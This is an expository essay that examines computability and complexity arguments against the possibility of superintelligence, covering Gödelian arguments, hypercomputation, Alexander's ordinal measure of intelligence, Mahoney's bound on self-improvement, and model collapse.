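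Even that one ability belongs to an idealized mind. Lucas concedes that no human mathematician might be able to work out the Gödel sentence of a machine as complicated as a mind, and suggests that others could help. The philosopher David Boyer pointed out that everything a person says and does in a lifetime is finite, so some machine could reproduce all of it after the fact. Lucas answers that a mind also includes what the person could have done. Penrose answers a similar objection by arguing that a table of stored answers to every possible line of questioning would be exponentially larger than the person it imitates, and that whoever compiled it would need to understand mathematics to get the answers right. Both replies are reasonable as accounts of what it is to have a mind, but neither identifies a task that people actually perform and computers cannot.

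If the human mind is a machine, Gödel's theorem guarantees that a better mathematician is possible, at least in an idealized sense. Let F be a sound system that proves exactly what humans could prove. Adding the axiom "F is consistent" gives another sound system, which proves all of this and at least one truth that humans could not prove. A computer could run the new system, but humans could not prove it sound, so they would have to take its extra theorems on trust.

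According to Krajewski, Post rejected the inference that man is not a machine but held that man cannot construct a machine that does all the thinking he can. If constructing a machine includes proving that it is sound, Post was right about any machine whose mathematics equals our own. But people can build things they do not fully understand. Gödel left open the possibility that a system produced by trial and error, or by training on examples, could equal us without anyone being able to prove it.

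Penrose extends the argument beyond mathematics. He holds that genuine understanding is non-computational and that sensitive enough questioning would eventually reveal that a computer lacks it. In *Shadows of the Mind* he wrote a dialogue with a brilliant robot mathematician, and he later commented that no computationally controlled robot could converse with such ease. This prediction now looks wrong, since language models converse fluently on most subjects. It also never followed from Gödel's theorem, which limits what a consistent system can prove and has no bearing on how well a machine can talk.

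Neither Lucas's argument nor Penrose's rules out artificial minds that are not computers. Penrose hopes for a new physics that would unite quantum theory with the physics of large objects, and he expects it to be non-computable. If brains exploit such physics, an artificial device might exploit it too, as Chalmers observed in defending his own argument for a singularity. Engineers could then use Penrose's theory to design a device that is not a computer. Lucas explicitly allows that a sufficiently complicated system of "valves and relays" might begin to have a mind of its own and answer its Gödel question correctly. He would no longer call it a machine, because no one could predict its behavior from its parts and how they fit together. He gives no reason why minds constructed in this way should be no more intelligent than human ones.

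## Arguments that rank minds and machines by what they can compute

Lucas and Penrose each looked for one thing that people can do and a given machine cannot. In 2012, Bringsjord and the computer scientist Jiří Wiedermann each made a more ambitious argument. They sorted minds and machines into classes by the problems each could solve with unlimited time, and argued that AI cannot move from its own class to a higher one. Bringsjord places human minds above every Turing machine, while Wiedermann thinks that minds are computational and that people and machines face the same limits. Both conclude that there will be no superintelligence.

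### Problems beyond Turing machines

No Turing machine can solve the halting problem, but a machine could if it had an "oracle", a component that supplies the right answer to any halting question. Turing introduced this idea in 1939. A machine that can solve problems no Turing machine can is called super-Turing, and what it does is called hypercomputation. Such machines are well defined mathematically, but nobody has built one or shown that physics allows one. Even a machine with an oracle could not solve the halting problem for machines like itself, because the proof that no program can predict whether every program stops also works for programs that use the oracle. Solving that problem would take a stronger oracle, and so on without end.

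Logicians use the arithmetical hierarchy to rank unsolvable problems by the form of the question. Two of its levels matter here:

- A Σ₁ question asks whether there is a number y with some property that a computer can check. "Does this program ever stop?" is an example, since it asks whether there is a y such that the program has stopped after y steps.
- A Σ₂ question asks whether there is a number y such that something checkable holds for every number z. "Does this program stop on only finitely many inputs?" is an example. The answer is yes if there is a y such that, for every z, the program does not stop within z steps on any input from y to z.

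If the answer to a Σ₁ question is yes, a computer will eventually confirm it by trying each y in turn. That doesn't work for Σ₂, because checking every z would never end. A machine with a halting oracle could confirm the yes answers by using the oracle to determine, for each y, whether a search for a counterexample z would ever stop. Higher levels add more alternations of "there is" and "for every", and each contains problems that no lower level does.

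The busy beaver problem, which the mathematician Tibor Radó posed in 1962, shows how quickly such questions become unmanageable. It concerns all Turing machines with n states and two symbols, where a state is a pair of instructions, one for each symbol the machine might be reading. Every machine starts on a blank tape, and some run forever. The problem is to find the longest run among those that stop.

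| States | Steps in the longest run that ends |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 6 |
| 3 | 21 |
| 4 | 107 |
| 5 | 47,176,870 |
| 6 | more than 2↑↑↑5 |

An online collaboration called the Busy Beaver Challenge proved the five-state value in 2024, and the six-state bound dates from 2025. The number 2↑↑↑5 is a tower of exponents, 2 to the power 2 to the power 2 and so on. The number of twos in it equals the value of another such tower, which has 65,536 twos.

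No program can compute these values for every n. If one could, we could solve the halting problem for machines that start on a blank tape by running each machine for the maximum number of steps. A machine still running after that would never stop. Any larger number would also work as a cutoff, so the values must grow faster than every computable function.

### Bringsjord's two arguments

Bringsjord, who has also accused believers in the singularity of relying on faith, replied to Chalmers in *Belief in The Singularity is Logically Brittle* (2012). He labels Turing-level systems M2 and super-Turing systems M3. As Chalmers reconstructs it, the main argument runs as follows:

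1. Ordinary AI is a Turing-level system.
2. Turing-level systems can never create super-Turing systems.
3. So no series of machines that starts with ordinary AI will reach AI++.
4. At least one premise of Chalmers's argument for a singularity is therefore false.

The third step needs a further premise, that AI++ must be super-Turing. In a secondary argument, Bringsjord holds that AI will never even reach the human level, because humans are super-Turing and AI is not. Together the arguments would cover both possibilities. If humans are Turing-level, machines might match them but could not far surpass them, and if humans are super-Turing, machines could not match them.

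In an interview for Mind Matters News' *What AI Machines Won't Be Able to Achieve* (2022), Bringsjord calls the singularity a "mathematical impossibility". Theorems limit what each class of machines can do, and he argues that they would be meaningless if a machine could exceed its limit by building a smarter machine. In his view, machines within a class can only get faster, and speed is not intelligence. Nobody asks how long Aristotle took to invent logic, or thinks less of Proust for labouring over a sentence. Bringsjord also cites Gödel in support, though Gödel did not think he had a proof.

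The second premise is based on a theorem. If one Turing machine writes a program and another runs it, the pair cannot compute anything that a single machine could not, because one machine could do both jobs. Chalmers makes four replies, two aimed mainly at each argument.

### Does superintelligence have to be super-Turing?

Chalmers objects that a system's computational class does not determine its intelligence. If humans are Turing-level, then mice, apes, ordinary people and Einstein all belong to the same class, although they differ enormously in intelligence. Bringsjord gives no reason to think that any human is near the top of this class, so it may also include AI+ and AI++.

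This seems to refute the main argument as it stands. A mouse brain running a million times faster would not discover relativity, which counts against the possible reply that Turing-level systems differ only in speed. Bringsjord's own remarks also count against that reply. In the same interview, he accuses people who forecast AI from processor speeds of a "hardware fetish", because he thinks the hard part is finding the right process to run. If he is right, a machine could become more intelligent by finding better processes, without getting faster or leaving the Turing level.

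Chalmers's objection relies on Gödel's theorem, which guarantees only that a mathematician slightly better than us is possible. To show that anything more is possible, Chalmers has to rely on his positive argument for a singularity.

He also objects that the theorem covers only a very limited kind of creation, in which a machine has nothing to work with except its internal resources and digital inputs and outputs. If there are super-Turing processes in nature, an AI that could observe and manipulate the world could study them and then send out computable instructions for assembling a super-Turing machine.

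Bringsjord's statement that "a machine at one level cannot create a machine at another level" does not extend from programs to machines that handle physical objects. For example, there are endless sequences of digits that no program can generate. But a computer-controlled factory could connect a Geiger counter to a computer, and if quantum mechanics is right about radioactive decay, the clicks would almost certainly form such a sequence. The device could not solve the halting problem, but it would do something that the factory's computer cannot do alone.

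Chalmers's reply is conditional, because nobody has found a physical process that solves the halting problem. But if no such process exists, humans cannot be using one, and it is hard to see why a machine would need one to surpass them.

### Do minds hypercompute?

The secondary argument needs the premise that humans are super-Turing. Chalmers replies that there is little reason to believe this. Bringsjord does not argue for it in his commentary, and Chalmers thinks the Gödelian arguments Bringsjord has used elsewhere fail. This reply is a little hasty, because some of Bringsjord's arguments for hypercomputing minds differ from those of Lucas and Penrose.

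One of them starts from what is merely possible. Bringsjord and Arkoudas (2004), in *The modal argument for hypercomputing minds*, reason roughly as follows, if we strip the modal argument down as one reviewer did:

1. It is logically impossible for a Turing machine to solve the halting problem.
2. We can imagine a person performing infinitely many steps in a finite time, so it is logically possible, if perhaps not physically possible, for a person to solve it.
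3. So a person is not a Turing machine.

But we can imagine the same of a laptop. If its first step took a second and each later step took half as long as the one before, it would complete infinitely many steps in two seconds, so by the same reasoning a laptop is not a Turing machine. In a sense this is correct, since a Turing machine is a mathematical object and neither laptops nor people are. But then the argument gives no reason to think people can solve any problem that laptops cannot.

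Bringsjord also co-wrote *A new Gödelian argument for hypercomputing minds*, which builds on Gödel's remark that the power of the human mind is "converging to infinity". Its central idea is that people who can work out the busy beaver value for n states can eventually work it out for n + 1. If that holds for every n, people can work out every value, which no Turing machine can do. The paper presents this argument as "formidable, not conclusive".

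The history of the problem gives the idea only weak support. About forty years passed between the proofs of the four-state and five-state values, and the five-state proof relied on computers to sort through millions of machines. To get the six-state value, someone must determine whether a machine called Antihydra ever stops. In effect, Antihydra starts with the number 8 and repeatedly multiplies by one and a half, rounding down: 8, 12, 18, 27, 40, 60 and so on. It stops if the list ever contains more than twice as many odd numbers as even ones. This looks extremely unlikely, but as of 2025 nobody had proved that it never happens.

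Logicians have constructed a much larger machine, with 745 states, that stops only if the standard axioms of set theory contradict one another. If the axioms are consistent, no one can use them to prove the busy beaver value for 745 states, because that would amount to using them to prove their own consistency. To go on, people would have to keep adding new axioms and choose correctly every time. The claim that they can always do this is close to Lucas's assumption about Gödel sentences, and it needs an argument just as much.

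In the Mind Matters News interview, Bringsjord argues from set theory instead. He points out that mathematicians reason about infinite sets, and that an infinite object cannot go into an algorithm. But an infinite object cannot go into a textbook either, so mathematicians write finite proofs about infinite sets, and computers routinely check such proofs. Bringsjord also challenged his opponents to produce an AI that contributes to mathematics, and he denied that a machine could turn a given sentence into a coherent 500-word story. AI systems now do both. Neither task was a good test of hypercomputation, because proofs and stories are finite strings of symbols, and a Turing machine can print any finite string.

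None of this shows that human minds are Turing-level. The philosopher Proudfoot, writing about mind uploading in *Software Immortals*, calls it "mere speculation" that all the brain activity relevant to behaviour is Turing-computable. Chalmers's reply therefore leaves the question open, but a proof that relies on one answer fails unless that answer is established.

Chalmers replies that even if Bringsjord is right about minds, the rest of the secondary argument fails. If people are natural systems, engineers might build an artificial system that exploits whatever brains exploit. Chalmers gives Penrose the same answer. Bringsjord rules this out by assuming that the resources for creating AI do not go beyond the Turing level. According to Chalmers, Bringsjord gives no argument for this premise. The premise is also odd for him to hold, because those resources include human designers, who are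 super-Turing on his view. The theorem about what Turing-level systems can create would not apply to them.

Bringsjord could avoid this reply by denying that people are wholly natural. He shows some sympathy for the idea in the interview, where he repeats Descartes's point that a thought, unlike a physical thing, cannot be cut in half. If minds are not physical, engineers may have nothing to copy. But computability theory does not support this claim about what minds are made of. Bringsjord also does not seem to regard super-Turing machines as hopeless. His laboratory's publications (RAIR Lab, 2022) include a 2013 paper he co-wrote, *Small steps toward hypercomputation via infinitary machine proof verification and proof generation*.

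### Wiedermann's model of a mind

Wiedermann (2012), in *A computability argument against superintelligence*, starts from computationalism, the view that Bringsjord rejects. His argument rests on four statements that he calls theses:

1. Any finite cognitive system is equivalent to an interactive finite transducer.
2. Evolving automata can capture any computational process, and so can interactive Turing machines with advice.
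3. Cognitive systems are equivalent to evolving automata, or to interactive Turing machines with advice.
4. The computational power of human-level intelligence does not exceed Σ₂.

He explains that the first premise cannot be formally proved, because "finite cognitive system" is not formally defined, although someone could refute it by designing a system that does not fit. The same is true of the other three. All four are bridge premises, which link mathematical models to cognition as the Church–Turing thesis links Turing machines to rote calculation. The paper's theorems concern only the models.

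An interactive finite transducer is a device with a finite number of states that turns an endless stream of inputs into an endless stream of outputs. Wiedermann thinks no physical object of fixed size can compute more than such a device can, since quantum physics limits a kilogram of matter in a litre of space to about 10³¹ bits. A brain that never grew would therefore rank below a Turing machine, which can always use more tape.

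Wiedermann represents growth and evolution with an evolving automaton, which is an infinite sequence of transducers that operate one at a time. Each transducer keeps some of the previous one's states, so information is passed on, and a schedule fixes when the next one takes over. A new transducer might represent a larger memory, a rebuilt machine or a new species. There may be no algorithm that generates the sequence, because the changes can come from evolutionary pressure or unpredictable encounters with the outside world.

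A Turing machine with advice is the software counterpart. It reads an endless stream of symbols and occasionally receives an extra string, called advice, from outside. The advice can depend on how many symbols the machine has read but not on which ones, and it need not be computable. Wiedermann and Jan van Leeuwen had proved that these interactive machines are exactly as powerful as evolving automata.

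With the right advice, such a machine can solve the halting problem. For programs of a given length, the advice is the one that runs longest before stopping. The machine runs it alongside the program in question, and if the advice program finishes first, the other will never stop. The busy beaver results are real examples of such advice. The five-state champion halts after 47,176,870 steps, so an ordinary computer can quickly determine whether any other five-state machine halts on a blank tape by running it for that many steps.

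Wiedermann infers that cognitive systems can be super-Turing. He also shows that machines can solve more problems when given larger amounts of advice, which gives infinite hierarchies with infinitely many levels above the human one. But he sees no practical way to reach those higher levels, since the theorems show only that suitable advice exists, not how to get it. Yampolskiy (2015), in *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software*, includes this argument in a survey of possible limits on self-improving software.

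"Super-Turing" means much less here than it does for Bringsjord. It describes only the whole infinite sequence. A Turing machine could reproduce any finite part, so humanity could last a billion years without doing anything super-Turing in this sense. The term also doesn't distinguish people from computers, because a computer that learns from an unpredictable world and gets new hardware every few years is an evolving automaton too.

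### The Σ₂ bound and the busy beaver

Wiedermann supports his fourth thesis by citing Penrose, who suggested that the human mind might be able to decide Σ₂ questions, and several researchers who reached similar conclusions by studying computations that never end. He also describes the red-green Turing machine, a model he devised with van Leeuwen. This is an ordinary Turing machine, except that it never halts and each of its states is either red or green. It accepts an input if it eventually turns green and stays green. It solves the halting problem by simulating the given program, showing red while the program runs and green once it has stopped. Wiedermann compares the colour changes to a person wavering between yes and no over a hard problem.

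"There is a step after which every state is green" has the form of a Σ₂ statement, and red-green machines do recognize exactly the Σ₂ problems. But their extra power comes entirely from a loose definition of an answer, which counts a machine as saying yes if it eventually stays green. As with the self-correcting machine that ends up affirming every true Gödel sentence, an observer can't tell when the machine has changed its answer for the last time. A laptop with enough memory could run any red-green program, so if human thought reaches towards Σ₂ in this way, computers already do too. Wiedermann would presumably accept this.

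He then defines superintelligence as the ability to solve problems that the human mind cannot solve even in principle, and argues that faster hardware will not provide it. His example is the busy beaver. In 2012 he gave the six-state value as more than 10²⁸⁷⁹, and for ten states he derived a lower bound equal to a power tower of 7,625,597,484,987 threes. The six-state bound from 2025 is larger than his ten-state bound.

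If computers doubled in speed every year, the number of years before one could run the six-state champion to the end in a second would be roughly the logarithm of the length of the run. Taking the logarithm of a tower of twos removes only one two, so the wait in years would be a tower almost as tall as the run itself. Doubling the speed every second instead would make no visible difference to the tower's height.

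The calculation is correct, but it concerns brute force, and nobody used brute force to find the six-state bound. No computer has ever run the machine behind that bound to the end. Its discoverer found regularities in the machine's behaviour and used them to skip ahead, which proved that it stops. A more intelligent system could presumably find regularities that people miss, and so determine whether some machines stop when people can't. Turing's theorem means it could not do this for every machine, but neither can people. Wiedermann notes that his thesis does not claim that humans can solve every Σ₂ problem. This leaves a gap between what people can do and the upper bound he places on them, so his argument does not rule out a machine that is far more capable than people but still below the bound.

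He also concedes a great deal by expecting future systems to solve the problems that people can solve in principle "substantially faster and more reliably than humans", because of their different technology and potentially unlimited knowledge. Those problems include everything that scientists and engineers have ever worked out, including how to design better computers. A machine that did all this much better than any person would be ultraintelligent by Good's definition. Chalmers would not count greater speed alone, but these systems could also be more reliable and know more.

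Wiedermann mentions one possible route to the higher levels. Some solutions of general relativity seem to allow a computer unlimited time to run while only a finite time passes for an observer near a black hole, who could then learn whether the computer ever stopped. He thinks this route depends on progress in physics.

### Conflicting premises

Bringsjord's secondary argument and Wiedermann's argument cannot both be sound. Wiedermann finds it conceivable that AI will eventually reach the human level, which Bringsjord says is impossible. Wiedermann holds that the same computability limits apply to natural and artificial intelligence, whereas Bringsjord's argument requires the limits to differ. Bringsjord also says that a Turing-level machine can never rise above that level, but in Wiedermann's model an evolving automaton can do so if it receives the right information from outside. This supports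 Chalmers's point that a machine in contact with the world can draw on more than its own program. Someone persuaded by either Bringsjord's or Wiedermann's argument therefore has reason to doubt the other, and their shared denial of superintelligence does not strengthen either argument.

Bringsjord's and Wiedermann's conceptions of intelligence are much closer. Bringsjord measures intelligence by computational class and Wiedermann by the set of problems a system could solve, and both allow unlimited time. On either measure, Einstein and everyone else are equally intelligent, and so are a cheap computer with enough memory and the largest data centre.

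Speed can determine whether a problem gets solved at all, though Bringsjord is right that nobody should mark Proust down for writing slowly. A physicist who would need ten thousand years to find a theory will never find it, so a machine that finds it in a week has done something no physicist can. Bringsjord's definition of intelligence excludes this difference. Wiedermann expects machines to have this advantage but does not call it superintelligence.

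## Theorems on whether a machine can build a smarter machine

Bringsjord's claim that machines cannot create super-Turing machines is a form of the older idea that nothing can make something greater than itself. If this were true of intelligence, Good's intelligence explosion could never start, because no machine could design a better one. Several authors have turned the idea into theorems. The proofs are short and sound, so the dispute is over whether their assumptions fit real machines and the people who build them.

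### The maker and the thing made

The mathematician John von Neumann began to study self-reproducing machines in the late 1940s. Machines seemed able to make only simpler machines, yet living things had evolved into more complex ones. His answer, described in *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, 2026), was that machines below a critical size make only things less complex than themselves, while machines above it can make others that are equally or more complex, and the process can become "explosive". By complexity he meant the ability to do difficult things, but he never found an exact definition.

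Yampolskiy presents the opposite view as a proof by contradiction. Suppose a program R cannot solve a problem X but rewrites itself into a program that can. R did the rewriting, so the rewriting was part of R's way of solving X. R could therefore solve X, which contradicts the supposition.

This argument uses "can solve" in two senses. Nobody can multiply two 100-digit numbers in a second, but people have built computers that do. If we credit people with everything their machines do, people can multiply that fast, and no machine can ever outperform its maker. If we credit them only with what they do unaided, the computer outperforms its makers and there is no contradiction. Crediting people with the computer's work doesn't make the computer any less powerful. In *Complexity and Intelligence*, Yudkowsky compares this reasoning to inferring that Einstein's mother must have been an excellent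 physicist. Yampolskiy himself treats the question as open.

### Measuring intelligence with ordinals

A theorem about whether a machine can build a smarter machine needs a scale for comparing the two. In *Measuring the intelligence of an idealized mechanical knowing agent*, the logician Alexander (2019) uses ordinals, which continue the whole numbers past infinity. The first infinite ordinal, ω, comes after all the whole numbers. It is followed by ω + 1, ω + 2 and so on, and ω·2 comes after all of those. There is no last ordinal, but counting down from any ordinal always ends after finitely many steps. For example, the first step down from ω lands on a whole number, and if that number is a million, at most a million steps remain.

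Alexander represents ordinals by programs that print other programs. A program is added to a list if every program it prints is already on the list. Its ordinal is the smallest one larger than the ordinals of all the programs it prints.

| Program | What it prints | Ordinal |
|---|---|---|
| P₀ | nothing | 0 |
| P₁ | P₀ | 1 |
| P₂ | P₁ | 2 |
| P_ω | P₀, P₁, P₂ and so on for ever | ω |
| P_ω₊₁ | P_ω | ω + 1 |

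A program that prints itself can't join the list, because it would have to be on the list already to qualify. Writing P_ω requires noticing the pattern in the earlier programs and replacing endless repetition with a loop. Programs for much larger ordinals depend on patterns among the patterns, and Alexander conjectures that each such leap takes more intelligence than the one before.

His agents are heavily idealized. Each sits in an empty room forever and only states facts. It knows only truths, it knows every logical consequence of what it knows, and a Turing machine could enumerate its knowledge. Its intelligence level is the smallest ordinal larger than the ordinal of every program it knows to be on the list. For example, an agent that recognizes P₀, P₁, P₂ and so on, but nothing beyond them, has level ω.

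Agent A totally endorses agent B if A knows that everything B knows is true, and A also knows B's code, in the sense that A can write programs that list what B knows. Alexander proves that A's level is then strictly higher than B's:

1. A knows B's code, so A can write a program Q that prints exactly those programs that B knows to be on the list.
2. A knows that B is truthful, so A knows that everything Q prints is on the list.
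3. A knows the rule for the list, so A can conclude that Q is on it too.
4. Q's ordinal is the smallest one larger than the ordinals of everything B recognizes, which is B's level.
5. A recognizes Q, so A's level is higher than Q's ordinal, and therefore higher than B's level.

Alexander then applies the theorem to machines that design machines. A designer presumably knows the code of what it designs. Gödel had remarked that a creator must know all the properties of his creatures, since they have only the ones he gave them. The designer would also want its successor to believe no mathematical falsehoods. If both assumptions hold, the designer totally endorses its successor and is more intelligent than it. Alexander concludes that an intelligence explosion, "if not ruled out, is at least not a foregone conclusion".

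### Knowing that a successor is truthful

Alexander's theorem requires a machine to know that its successor is truthful, not just to want it to be. For example, a program can print its own complete code, and the copy has the same level as the original. By the theorem, the original therefore cannot totally endorse the copy. It has the copy's code, so it must lack the knowledge that the copy is truthful. Reinhardt had already proved that no agent of this kind can totally endorse itself. Since a machine can still copy itself exactly, building a machine does not require totally endorsing it.

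A machine can even build something above its own level. The agent at level ω does not recognize P_ω, but it can still write P_ω down and build a successor that has all of the agent's knowledge plus the assumption that P_ω is on the list. The agent is guessing and cannot prove that the guess is safe, but the assumption is true, so the successor is truthful and its level is at least ω + 1.

AI developers are in a similar position. They have the complete code of a language model, including the billions of numbers adjusted in training, so they meet half of Alexander's condition. But nobody can prove that everything the model asserts is true, because some of it is false. Developers find out how good a model is by testing it.

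Alexander also proves a result that someone who rejects his measure can accept. There is no infinite sequence of agents in which each totally endorses the next, because their levels would have to descend forever. But such a sequence can have any finite length, so an intelligence explosion could run for a million generations before stopping, which would be more than enough for the kind of explosion Good and Chalmers describe.

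The measure also leaves out much of what people expect from a superintelligence. Two agents that state the same facts have the same level, even if one is a thousand times faster. Being better at running experiments doesn't raise an agent's level either, since Alexander's agents neither act nor observe. To the objection that a successor could learn from the world after its creation, he replies that it will have made only finitely many observations by any given moment, and that we could tell the designer what they were. But this compares the successor with a better-informed designer than the one that built it.

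Chalmers argues that if each generation gains at least δ in intelligence, later generations eventually exceed any given level. In one of Alexander's examples, by contrast, a master agent spends eternity designing better and better sub-agents but keeps each of them below its own level. This is possible on the ordinal scale, since 1, 2, 3 and so on rise without end and never reach ω. Chalmers's inference holds if ordinary numbers measure intelligence, but that is a further assumption.

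Alexander allows an exception for collaboration. If two machines each write half of the code for a third and keep their halves secret from each other, neither knows the whole code. The theorem then does not apply, and the third machine may be more intelligent than either of them. Alexander (2020), in *AGI and the Knight-Darwin Law*, compares this to the biological principle that no line of organisms can reproduce asexually forever. He says that an AGI cannot create a more intelligent one "without outside help".

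Secrecy could make a better machine possible, but only because it removes the knowledge on which the theorem depends. Not knowing whether the machine is truthful has the same effect, and a lone designer can easily be in that position.

### Mahoney's limit on complexity

Other theorems measure a machine by its algorithmic complexity, also called Kolmogorov complexity, which is the length of the shortest program that produces it. A string of a million zeros has very low complexity because one line of code can print it. The results of a million coin tosses almost certainly have a complexity of about a million bits, because no program much shorter than the results could reproduce them.

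It is slightly wrong to say that a machine can never produce a machine of greater algorithmic complexity. In *Is there a model for RSI?*, a message to the SL4 mailing list, McCabe (2008) quotes a counterexample by Peter de Blanc. A machine makes copies of itself, and each copy carries a model number one higher than the last. All its descendants are different, and there are only finitely many programs below any given length, so some descendants must be more complex than the first machine.

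The data-compression specialist Matt Mahoney found how fast complexity can grow. In *Is there a model for RSI?* (2008), he asked for a model of recursive self-improvement (RSI), in which a program improves itself and the improved version does the same. He wanted agents that work out their improvements for themselves, which excluded evolution under an external test of fitness and any outside information about how to improve. Three months later, in *A model of RSI*, he announced a self-improving program that he called "rather trivial".

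As Yampolskiy reports the model, a goal is a function that gives each output a score, and an improved program is one that does better by that score. The first program, P₁, prints an improved program P₂, which prints P₃, and so on. (These are not Alexander's programs.) Mahoney proves that the complexity of the nth program grows no faster than the logarithm of n. The reasoning is simple:

1. Write a program that contains P₁, the number n, and an instruction to run the current version, replace it with the version it prints, and repeat this n − 1 times.
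2. This program produces Pₙ, so the complexity of Pₙ is at most the program's length.
3. In binary, n has about log₂ n digits, and a simple way of marking where the number ends doubles this to about 2 log₂ n.
4. The complexity of Pₙ is therefore at most the length of P₁, plus 2 log₂ n, plus a constant for the instruction.

Suppose that P₁ is one megabyte long, or 8,000,000 bits, and that the instruction takes 1,000 bits. After a million generations, n has 20 binary digits, so the complexity is at most about 8,001,040 bits. After a billion generations, it is at most about 8,001,060 bits. With one generation for every atom in the observable universe, roughly 10⁸⁰, the limit is about 8,001,532 bits, less than 0.02 per cent above the length of P₁.

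The derivation requires a closed system. It reconstructs Pₙ from P₁ and n alone, which is possible only if nothing enters the system after the start. If each version read a megabyte of new data, the reconstructing program would have to contain all that data, and the limit could rise by a megabyte per generation. A source of truly random numbers would also break the limit.

### Complexity is not ability

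Mahoney's result matters for superintelligence only if greater ability requires greater complexity. De Blanc's machine suggests that ability and complexity are different, since a higher model number makes a machine more complex but no better at anything.

A program can also become much more capable with almost no increase in algorithmic complexity. DeepMind's program AlphaZero learned Go by playing against itself. A comment on the LessWrong post *contra anton on kolmogorov complexity and recursive self* compares AlphaZero after one game with AlphaZero after 10²⁰ games. Their complexities are almost equal, because the original code and the number of games are enough to describe either version. But anyone who wants a strong opponent today needs the trained version, and algorithmic complexity doesn't measure how long a short program takes to produce its result.

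A better program can also be simpler. To predict the path of a ball thrown on the Moon, one program might store a hundred measured positions and draw straight lines between them. Another might store the ball's initial position and velocity and apply the formula for a parabola. The second program is more accurate and could well be shorter. A string of random noise has about the highest complexity possible for its length, but it is useless for prediction.

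Yudkowsky gives a more extreme example in *Complexity and Intelligence*. A computer simulates the evolution of 10⁴⁴ organisms, one estimate of how many have ever lived on Earth, and prints the winner of the final round. The winner might be very intricate, but its complexity would be no greater than that of the program that defined the contest. He suggests that a few hundred bits might be enough to specify the laws of physics, and that a universe simulated from those laws could contain civilizations whose mathematicians might be far more capable than the person who typed in the program.

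According to one theorem, a program that solves the halting problem for every machine up to a certain size must have at least about that much complexity. This does not mean that adding complexity to a program will let it solve more cases. Yudkowsky would be astonished to find a 500-state machine that solved the halting problem for all machines of up to 50 states, so actual programs are probably far below the theorem's limit. He accepts that an isolated mind could not work out the busy beaver value for 100 states, but he doubts that letting it observe the outside world would help, since nothing it saw would be guaranteed to be the right answer.

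Isolation does limit which facts a machine can learn. If someone tosses a coin in another room, no machine can learn the result by redesigning itself. Another comment on the LessWrong post cites a theorem that only a highly complex program can learn to predict every sequence up to a high level of complexity. An isolated machine would therefore remain ignorant of much of what happens outside. It could still draw far more conclusions from the information it already had, just as someone who knows the axioms of arithmetic can still derive theorems they didn't know.

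### A theorem about endless novelty

In October 2026, Hegelich, Prenkaj and colleagues published a broader form of the same reasoning in *Co-Recursive Semantic Self-Extension*. They consider an intelligent system that keeps replacing its way of representing the world, and they model each representation as a formal system. They then ask whether a fixed, closed architecture could produce an endless series of such systems with something new in each. Such an architecture has a finite description, a computable rule for what it does next and a fixed starting point.

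Here, "new" means that each system adds at least c bits of information that no program could derive from the earlier ones, beyond a small allowance for bookkeeping. The complexity of the whole history then grows by at least c bits per step. But the architecture and n are enough to reconstruct the first n steps, so this complexity can't exceed a constant plus about 2 log₂ n. Steady growth eventually exceeds that limit, which is a contradiction. An architecture of 8,000,000 bits that added one such bit per step would reach the contradiction after little more than eight million steps.

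The theorem depends almost entirely on its definition of novelty, which excludes everything that a fixed procedure could generate, including some real progress. For example, a closed machine could start with Peano arithmetic and repeatedly add the axiom that the system so far is consistent. Each new system proves a truth that the last one could not, yet a few lines of code generate the whole series, so it does not count as novel. The machine could therefore keep gaining mathematical power forever without violating the theorem. Hegelich and colleagues point out that a short, fixed program can generate boundless apparent complexity, but they do not count this as open-ended intelligence because all the information was there from the beginning.

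They list four things that might change over time and let a system escape the limit: its language, its rules, its description of itself, and the external information available to it. Only external information is enough on its own. If a machine changes its language or rules by a computable procedure, that procedure is part of the fixed architecture and the proof still applies. They argue similarly that a finite group of closed machines is just a larger closed machine.

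They propose letting different agents share a lasting memory with no size limit. Blank memory of any size adds no information, so the agents need to have different experiences of the world and record them, as people do in libraries. AI systems that learn from the internet, users and experiments already receive this kind of information.

### Prediction by a machine that can change only itself

Benthall (2015), in *Don't Fear the Reaper*, examines what a machine can gain without such information. He replies to the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who models the growth of intelligence as the effort put into improving a system divided by the system's "recalcitrance", or resistance to improvement. Benthall argues that becoming more intelligent involves making better predictions, so there will be no autonomous intelligence explosion if a machine cannot improve its predictions by modifying itself.

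He represents prediction with Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for updating probabilities on evidence. A machine begins with a prior, the probability it gives each hypothesis before seeing any data. Suppose it gives equal probability to two hypotheses, that a coin is fair and that it lands heads 80 per cent of the time, and then sees three heads in a row. The biased coin would do this with probability 0.512 and the fair one with probability 0.125, so the probability that the coin is biased is now 0.512 ÷ (0.512 + 0.125), or about 80 per cent. A smarter machine with the same prior and data would get the same answer, and would have to see more tosses to become more certain.

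Benthall identifies four ways to predict better:

- Compute the answer more accurately. The limit is perfect accuracy.
- Compute it faster. The limit is the speed of the hardware.
- Start from a better prior. Without data, a machine has no intelligent way to choose one.
- Get better data. This has no known limit, but the data have to come from outside.

The third point is true by definition, because Benthall counts anything a machine learns from data as revision of its prior. The first two limits are real, but a machine might be far from reaching them. A person can do the calculation perfectly on paper for three coin tosses, but cannot come close to doing so for a record of every chess rule and a million medical scans. Better methods could therefore bring large gains with no new data.

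*Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (Zenil, Uthamacumaran and Ozelim, 2026) quantifies this with a simple example. A single 1 is hidden in a row of 1,024 places, with zeros everywhere else, and the task is to find its position. The complete row contains 10 bits of information about that position. A machine with time to check only half the places gains 5.5 bits on average. A machine fast enough to check every place gains all 10 bits from the same data.

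Benthall says that his argument is not decisive. His model describes a program confined to one computer with one set of data, and a machine that could acquire more hardware and data would escape his limits. AI companies spend heavily on hardware and data, though Benthall says both might become harder to find, which is a form of the argument from diminishing returns. He concludes that people worried about AI should pay more attention to who controls data.

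### Training on a model's own output

Developers can train a new language model on an almost unlimited amount of text written by an older one. Zenil and colleagues show why this does not lead to endless self-improvement if the new model learns only to imitate the old one.

Let Q be the old model's probabilities for different pieces of text, and let R be the new model's. Training penalizes the new model whenever it assigns low probability to a text the old one wrote. The average penalty is H(Q) + D(Q‖R). The first term measures how unpredictable the old model's writing is, and the new model cannot change it. The second measures how much R differs from Q and is zero only if they are identical, so perfect training reproduces the old model exactly.

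Imperfect training can make each model worse than the last, a process researchers call model collapse. If a rare phrase is missing from the sample of text, a model that copies the sample will never use it, and neither will its successors. In a simple model where each generation copies N samples from the last, the expected diversity falls by a fraction 1/N per generation. With 1,000 samples per generation, about 37 per cent of the original diversity remains after 1,000 generations.

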